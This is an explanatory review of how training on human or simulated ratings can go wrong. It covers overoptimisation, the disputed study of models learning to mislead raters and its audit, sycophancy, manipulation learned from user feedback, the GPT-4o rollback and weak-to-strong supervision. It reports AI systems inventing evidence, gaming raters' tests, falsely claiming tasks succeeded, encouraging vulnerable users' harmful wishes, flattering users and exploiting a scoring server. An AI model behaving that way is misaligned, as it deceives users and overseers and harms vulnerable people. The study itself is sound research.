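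One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. They reward only revenue and engagement. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the rewarded attributes first raises the total to 20, with all four at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

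Driving an attribute to its minimum can be harmless. If the value in the layout example were a + b, it would be 1 however the policy divided its effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually does harm, whichever attributes the reward includes, if two conditions hold. First, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, which tends to happen when returns diminish or each further gain requires giving up more. Second, at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

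Economists had described the same problem in how people are paid. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills the tests covered. The paper also models a building contractor who divides effort between work that can be measured, such as finishing on time, and essential work that cannot, such as attention to detail. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

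This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus. The closest equivalent for a language model is that it can already write passable answers before it is trained on ratings, so a developer can choose to train it on them only a little or not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That would not help when the same policy produces both an answer's layout and its facts.

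In these examples, the policy merely neglects what raters cannot see. Deceptive inflation, covered in the previous section, can also result from effort directed at making the work look better than it is.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often limit how far training can move a policy from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training on ratings. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

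$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here π(x) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer x, and π₀(x) is the probability that the reference policy does. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if the trained policy often gives answers that the reference policy almost never gives. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the divergence.

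Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if errors in the reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose that for one answer in a billion from the reference policy, an error pushes the reward above 1,000. A new policy could give such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 1 or more, with a divergence of only 0.013. If one answer in 10¹⁸ has a reward above a million, giving those answers one time in a million would raise the average reward by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003. So the policy's reward can rise with almost no penalty while its answers are, on average, no better than before.

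With normally distributed errors, the same trick requires more divergence as the errors get larger. Giving answers with an error above 10 one time in ten requires a divergence of about 5, and giving answers with an error above 100 one time in a hundred requires about 50. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

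Their theorem shows that bad policies with almost no penalty exist, but it does not show that training would find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The rewards for 16,000 chatbot answers looked approximately normal, and those for random text were also mostly consistent with light tails. They then used a search method designed for attacking language models to find text with an unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best of this text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. They did not search every possible text, so an extreme error could still exist.

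A reward with an upper limit rules out this failure. A rating from 1 to 5 already has a limit, and a developer can impose one on a reward model's output. The limit is a drawback if the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a share-trading system with a capped reward could be scored the same for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

The effect of optimisation depends on how errors relate to the true goal, as well as on how heavy their tails are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the true goal is further from being met. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal towards zero instead of leaving it unchanged.

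### Behaviour that raters never saw

In the Pong example from the first section, the policy reached situations that no rater had judged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that language models have the same problem. Training moves the policy away from the earlier version whose answers raters judged, so the reward model scores answers unlike any in its training data.

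A reward model with a very low average error can still fail this way. Suppose the earlier policy gives a strange kind of answer one time in 10,000, and the reward model scores it 10 points too high. That mistake adds only 0.001 points to the average error, so it would barely show in a test on the earlier policy's answers. If those 10 points make the strange answer the highest-scoring one, a policy that maximises the reward will give it every time.

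Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and training then produces answers that are far too long. They report having seen this problem in other experiments.

Developers therefore cannot judge a reward model only by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) credits earlier work with distinguishing this accuracy from the performance of the policy trained with the reward model. The two are still related, though. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well.

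### How overoptimisation grows

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the standard early measurement of overoptimisation in 2022. Using human raters would have required a very large number of ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated "gold" rater and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of answers by GPT-3 models, always marking the higher-scoring one as better, and the researchers trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

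They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. The divergence is then at most about ln n − (n−1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. The second method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \ln d)$$

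The values of α and γ depend on the method and the reward model. In the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the first curve using values of n up to 1,000, then checked that it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

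Larger reward models had a smaller γ, so the gold score fell less steeply. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Normal errors that were independent of quality would not have caused a decline, so something else must have. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers outside the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails and likewise suspect that the errors depended on quality, though they note that OpenAI's reward models may have differed from the public ones they tested.

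These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its rater. They cannot show the rater's own mistakes, because the gold score is correct by definition. If the gold rater had approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the gold score would have kept rising as the robot learned the trick. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work and give the robot as an example. They also warn against extrapolating to systems that can actively manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

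*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard of quality. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, overoptimisation can set in before training has gone through the data once.

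### Limits on optimisation

Staying close to the reference policy limits the damage from most kinds of error, including raters' mistakes, because a policy has to change to exploit them. Heavy-tailed errors are the exception, since a tiny change is enough. But a limit on divergence applies equally to changes that improve the policy and changes that exploit errors. Giving the strange answer in the example every time would require a divergence of 9.2, but a limit of 1 would still allow the policy to give it about 15% of the time.

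Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not produce a better policy at any given divergence, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. Developers also have to know when to stop, and the ratings don't show them. Training should stop at a = 0.5 for the policy that moves its effort into layout, but its ratings keep rising past that point.

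Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a policy can usefully go with a given amount of data. In their model, each possible answer has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in average quality over the reference policy is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the limit on divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A policy can only gain by choosing among answers that the comparisons say something about, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Even if every answer were relevant to every question (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The divergence worth allowing would rise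 from 7.6 to 14.5. More divergence than that adds no possible gain and risks overoptimisation.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it also held when they added random noise to the labels. The rater was again a model whose scores counted as the truth, so the result applies to limited data and random error but not to raters who consistently prefer worse answers.

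Collecting fresh ratings during training helps address unfamiliar behaviour. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by γd ln k. This offsets part of the decline but does not reduce the share of the reward that comes from independent noise.

Wolf and colleagues tested this with four rounds of training on a small language model. In each round, a simulated rater with 7 billion parameters compared new answers to each of 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, and the results were much better when the reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. For most methods, gains diminished after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

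This simulated rater recognised every fault by definition, but fresh ratings from people correct only the faults that those people notice, as the first section noted. Wolf and colleagues also tried training on the lowest score that any of their reward models gave. Combining reward models can guard against errors peculiar to one model, but not against a mistake that all of them learned from the same raters.

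Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for attributes missing from the reward. The first is for the system to keep those attributes unchanged, so that any increase in a reward that correctly values the rest is a real improvement. They concede that this is hard when the missing attributes are many and unknown. The second is for the person to keep updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided that the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. The proof assumes that the person sees the full state of the world before each update. In the layout example, the raters would have to notice that fact-checking was declining, which they could not see.

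## Does training on ratings teach models to look right instead of being right?

A simulated rater like Gao and colleagues' cannot show whether training makes human raters make mistakes more often. Testing this requires human raters, tasks with known answers, and outputs from the same model before and after training. The study by Wen and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, had all of these. Researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary training on ratings teaches models to mislead people, but a later audit found serious flaws in its experiments.

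### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters for each of two tasks, first to imitate good examples and then by reinforcement learning. In the reading task, the model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

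The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The general one was trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies. For programming, the researchers used the two-test reward described in the first section.

The raters were more careful than most. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping mainly those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. They paid raters more for correct verdicts. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions, with up to three minutes per reading question and ten per programming question, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement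 learning.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while raters' approval rose by 9.4. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time.

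The most informative of these figures is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. The researchers calculated it only for questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison covers wrong outputs for the same questions. Raters accepted the outputs from after training much more often.

Error rates rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones could not have produced this result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049) because there were only ten raters. Raters did not try less hard either. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

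### What made the wrong outputs convincing

In the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the policy might defend one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. For a question about open-access publishing, it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained policy also quoted real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a rater who checked the quotation against the passage would find it there.

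Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater tried. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote, usually three to five. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set, whereas the earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognise as wrong. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. They contained fewer of the obvious indexing errors that raters looked for first.

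Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that people tend to write similar, simple tests, so a policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will often pass the others. Avoiding indexing errors and self-contradictions is a real improvement, but if training removes only the faults that raters can see, the remaining errors are the ones they miss.

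To check whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. In the reading task, training did not reward the policy for arguing well, so raters often marked themselves as unsure. In programming, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the results better. So reinforcement learning does not always make wrong outputs this convincing.

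The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically, using a small classifier on the policy's internal activity. This method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this study. A detector that works on deliberately planted faults may therefore miss unintended ones.

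### What the audit found in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the main pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each policy they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before reinforcement learning answered B in 88.5% of cases.

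The reason was in the code. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, although the stories averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question.

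A policy that guesses between two answers is right half the time. In the original experiment, accuracy went from about 52% before training to about 50% after, so the policy was probably guessing both times. Because the policy could seldom work out the correct answer, the lack of improvement is weak evidence about whether training on ratings favours persuasion over correctness.

(The control suggests that the policy could learn something. If it used the same shortened stories, which the paper does not specify, then correctness rose even though most of the relevant text was missing. The policy could have picked up patterns in how the right answers were worded.)

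For their corrected run, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. (An appendix describes the training curve as rising from 36% to 70%, which is also a large improvement.)

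Since several things had changed at once, the audit also tested the new model and prompts with the story again cut for the policy and withheld from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the new model or the new prompts must have removed that decline, and the audit did not test which. Its results therefore don't support its claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the problem.

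The audit counts a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. This definition excludes a policy that keeps guessing but argues more persuasively. Raters would still be worse off with such a policy, because they would accept more wrong answers.

The audit also used no human raters, so it shows that accuracy can improve under a better-informed reward model, but not whether people would find the remaining wrong answers more convincing. It reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run used eight specialised processors for about three days. The task-specific reward model never received the story either, so its results are also doubtful.

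The evidence from the programming experiment is stronger. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the policy could read most problems in full, and its reward depended partly on whether the program worked. The auditors did not rerun this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of its result.

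### The original team's reply

The original researchers replied that the reward model's flaws were deliberate. They argued that real raters with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that does not see the article imitates them realistically. They added that many companies also train on shortened texts because they lack the computing power for long ones. They had not instructed the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, and they considered the reward model different enough from the human raters for the effect on people to count as unintended. They acknowledged that what counts as unintended is debatable.

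Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices and presents its method as standard practice. They add that judges in the earlier study it imitated had other help, such as an opposing argument and a tool that checked quotations. Without such help, a judge who has not seen the story can assess an argument only by how it sounds.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Withholding the story from the reward model imitates a rater who cannot check the work, which is the situation in question, although the human raters did have the story and three minutes to consult it. Withholding the story from the policy imitates a worker who has not read the material and so has to bluff, regardless of who does the rating.

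A better test would give the policy the full story and the reward model none of it. The policy could then find the right answer, but its reward would depend on how convincing its argument sounded. Neither team reports running this combination. Accuracy might still rise if correct answers are easier to argue for, but it might not if wrong answers can be made to sound just as convincing.

### What still holds for raters who lack information

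The audit leaves one of the original findings largely intact. When a reward did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training produced wrong answers that raters accepted more often. The raters had read the instructions, earned more for judging correctly and used all the time they had. The audit did not repeat this measurement or give a reason to doubt their verdicts.

The reading experiments no longer give good support to the broader claim that ordinary training on ratings has this effect by default. In the corrected run, the policy earned more reward by becoming more accurate. A reward model that can check an answer at least some of the time will give more reward to a policy that gets answers right, if the policy is able to.

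A more accurate model can still make more persuasive mistakes. In the corrected run, 28% of the final answers were wrong. Suppose raters accepted 70% of those wrong answers, as they did after the original training. About 20% of all answers would then be both wrong and accepted, down from about 24% if raters initially accepted 47% of wrong answers. People would be misled slightly less often, but each remaining mistake would be harder to catch.

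Developers who inspect a few outputs themselves can also be misled. Wen and colleagues point out that such spot checks usually expose a badly chosen reward, because the outputs are obviously bad. The checks would not expose errors that look correct to the developer.

### Agreeing with the user

Models can also earn approval through sycophancy, which means affirming a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. A sycophantic model may, for instance, confirm a mistaken calculation or accept a false premise in a question. A user who holds the false belief will have trouble noticing the error.

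In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in human preference data. They found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Wen and colleagues note that in the human part of the study, the model that wrote the misleading answers had explicit instructions to deceive. That part of the study shows that such answers can persuade people, but not that training on ratings would produce them.

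Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns this bias into behaviour. They consider prompts that contain a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. Under the divergence penalty from the previous section, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{\lambda r}$, where r is the answer's reward and λ measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

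If p is the share of agreeing answers under the reference policy, training changes this share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}}-m_{\text{other}})}{Z}$$

Here m is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ within each group of answers, and Z is its average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average.

Even a mild bias among raters can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. The comparison formula in the first section converts this preference into a reward difference of about 0.41. If every agreeing answer has this advantage, training with λ = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to 27%. The share reaches 65% with λ = 5 and 94% with λ = 10.

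Shapira and colleagues point out that a policy is largely protected if it is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, because p(1−p) is then close to zero. In the same example, a policy that initially agrees one time in 1,000 would still agree less than 1% of the time with λ = 5. The protection weakens as training pushes harder, and with λ = 10 the policy would agree 5.5% of the time. The protection is also weakest on questions where the model is unsure, which may well be the ones raters find difficult.

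When λ is small, the average rewards of the two groups determine which becomes more common. As λ grows, the highest-scoring answers matter more. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 5, for an average of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 19%. With λ = 1, it rises to 59%. A developer who tested the reward model with only a little training would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy. Picking the best-rated of many answers has a similar effect, because extreme scores matter more as the number of candidates grows.

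The mathematics explains only how a bias grows. Shapira and colleagues trace its source to the raters, arguing that a reward model that favours agreement learned to do so from their choices. They tested this account on several models and datasets, adding bias to the ratings in different ways. Agreement often earned a higher reward, and the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

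One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference policy. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so somebody has to identify the prompts that contain a false belief. This is easy when the belief is a mistaken sum and much harder when it is a contested medical diagnosis.

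### Why users and paid raters create different incentives

A developer can collect annotator feedback, which comes from people paid to judge, or user feedback, which comes from people who use the system, and the choice matters in practice. Annotators normally have no personal stake in the conversations they judge. They follow instructions, and the developer can give them more time, check their work or replace them. Their main weakness is that they may not know the subject or what the user needed.

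Users know their own purposes better than annotators do, and may recognise bad advice about their own job. But they rate answers to questions they care about, often questions about themselves. A user who has just decided to leave a job may give a thumbs up to an answer that praises the decision, while an annotator would have no particular reason to prefer that answer. Users also choose when to leave feedback, and Potts and Sudhof found that most failures in their sample of conversations drew no complaint.

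The policy can also influence users more directly. An annotator usually compares finished answers, whereas a user talks to the system, may act on its advice, and then rates the experience. Changing the user's mood or plans can therefore raise the rating as much as improving the answer does. Some feedback, such as Chatbot Arena's, falls between the two kinds, because visitors choose their own prompts and receive little instruction, like users, but compare answers side by side, like annotators.

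Developers still have good reasons to want user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list three in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*: it is free to collect, it fits a company's interest in satisfied customers, and it could help a system adapt to each person. (Carroll later took part in the audit of the reading experiments.) Because a thumbs up or down rates a single reply, the usual comparison formula does not fit, so they used a training method designed for such ratings.

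### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The model trained on its best- and worst-rated conversations, held new ones, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising. The experiment used four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

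| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of a technical error | To claim success, discourage the booking or act as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | To leave out the drawbacks |
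| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking setting is another case of deceptive inflation, like the CUDA example in Lang and colleagues' theory. Users rate a false report of success above an honest error message because they cannot see the failed attempt. An annotator who saw only the conversation would make the same mistake, as would almost any user at first, but the user would eventually find out that there was no ticket. A later section discusses feedback collected after that point, which would be quite different.

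Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This is somewhat surprising, because the policy at first behaved well almost everywhere and the method found better-rated replies only by random variation. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were apparently enough to start the shift towards harmful behaviour.

These first results assume that every user rewards the harmful behaviour. That is realistic for the booking task, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy-style conversations, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated a mix of vulnerable users, who rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes, and others who did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else.

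Having a majority of good raters does not prevent this, because a policy that can recognise the vulnerable users can answer them differently and get good ratings from both groups. A test on randomly chosen users would also mostly miss the problem. If 2% of users are affected, a sample of 50 conversations would contain one such user on average, and more than a third of samples would contain none.

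The simulation made the vulnerable users easier to recognise than they might be in reality. Their background information implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Real users give less consistent clues, but they may have long conversation histories from which a capable model could infer a great deal.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety training reduced harmful behaviour only a little, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Removing conversations that another language model classified as harmful worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Such a filter is effectively a second rater, and training can exploit its errors too. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

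Williams and colleagues also gave some trained models a private space to reason before replying. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation of the user. More often, it justified whatever training had rewarded, although the models had not used such a space during training. Someone reading the reasoning might therefore conclude that the model sincerely considers a harmful reply helpful.

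No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic, particularly in the advice setting. The model was also small by current standards. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such reactions if some users have them, but they don't show how many people do.

### The GPT-4o update

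The effect of user feedback became visible in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the product's main model. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

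OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would be. Shapira and colleagues treat the case as consistent with their explanation, but note that most evidence of this kind does not separate the influence of the reward from that of the training method.

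Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems, but they question how strongly ordinary training on annotator feedback has this effect. The GPT-4o update does not settle the matter, because OpenAI had added user ratings to its existing rewards.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model cannot show whether training has made it sycophantic.

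## Can a model learn more than its raters know?

A model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, partly because their random errors cancel out. A more ambitious hope is that it could also avoid their systematic errors. A language model has learned from a great deal of text before anyone rates its answers, so the ratings may only have to indicate which task people want done, not how to do it.

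The hope that a model can learn more than its raters know rests on three premises. The first is that the model already represents the task well, so its internal activity contains the information needed to tell good work from bad. The second is that the ratings, though flawed, mostly favour better work. The third is that training finds the rule "do it well" before the rule "do what this rater would approve", because the first rule is simpler for a model that already represents the task. If all three hold, training on ratings from someone who always overlooks a certain bug could still produce a model that avoids it.

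Reasonable evidence suggests that models represent many tasks well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that, on many language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so the models already had the ability. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. But people have written a lot about most of these tasks, and that may not be true of work that no person can judge.

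Whether ratings mostly reflect true quality depends on the material. Programmers preferred the accepted human answer to ChatGPT's about two-thirds of the time, but after training, raters in one of the reading experiments in the previous section were wrong more often than right.

### Small models supervising large ones

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a supervisor is much less capable than the model it supervises. The models of 2023 were not far enough ahead of humans to test this with human supervisors, so the researchers used small models instead. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its performance as a ceiling for the student's.

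Weak-to-strong generalisation means that the student outperforms its supervisor. The researchers measured it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that labelled 56.6% of pictures correctly. A stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a PGR of 41.5%.

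The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
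| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The confidence remedy had the largest effect, though no remedy worked on every task. It added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's own predictions even where they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

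### Why reward modelling matters most

The third task, reward modelling, is the one that matters for training on human ratings, and it had the weakest results. A PGR of 10% means that if a supervisor predicted 60% of people's choices correctly and the ceiling was 70%, the student would predict only 61% correctly.

The extra training on answer text raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked brought it to 30–40%. The researchers call this second step cheating, since a developer who had correct labels would not need a weak supervisor.

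The "correct" labels in this task were comparisons by human raters, taken from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Even a PGR of 100% would have meant only that the student predicted human preferences as well as a model trained on them directly. The experiment shows that a large model struggles to recover human judgement from a small model's imitation of it, but it cannot show whether a large model would avoid the mistakes in human judgement.

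Burns and colleagues also did not train a policy on the resulting reward models, and they list resistance to overoptimisation as an open question.

Later work has improved on ordinary training, though the problem remains. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some of a weak supervisor's labels harm the strong student model. Their method trains a classifier to recognise questions the student can answer by itself, and uses the student's own labels for those. It beat competing methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, reports that a gap persisted in earlier work between students trained on weak supervisors' labels and models trained on correct ones. It adds that confidently wrong labels can do much more damage when the student is later given unfamiliar material.

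A much higher figure comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a 2026 project in which AI agents searched for better training methods. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, with small open models as supervisor and student. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, about 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production, and according to Anthropic's technical account, the agents sometimes exploited the scoring in unexpected ways. The agents also had a server that scored their attempts. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so nobody could run the same search on a task where only flawed ratings exist.

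### Errors that a student can copy

Training on a supervisor's labels rewards the student for repeating the supervisor's mistakes, so it is somewhat surprising that students outperformed their supervisors at all. They did copy some mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual students often agreed noticeably more. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward modelling task often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once.

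How much a student copies the errors in its labels depends on the pattern of those errors. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The student's accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but the student quickly learned the pattern when the errors fell on the longest questions. A rater who trusts long or confident answers also makes errors that follow a pattern.

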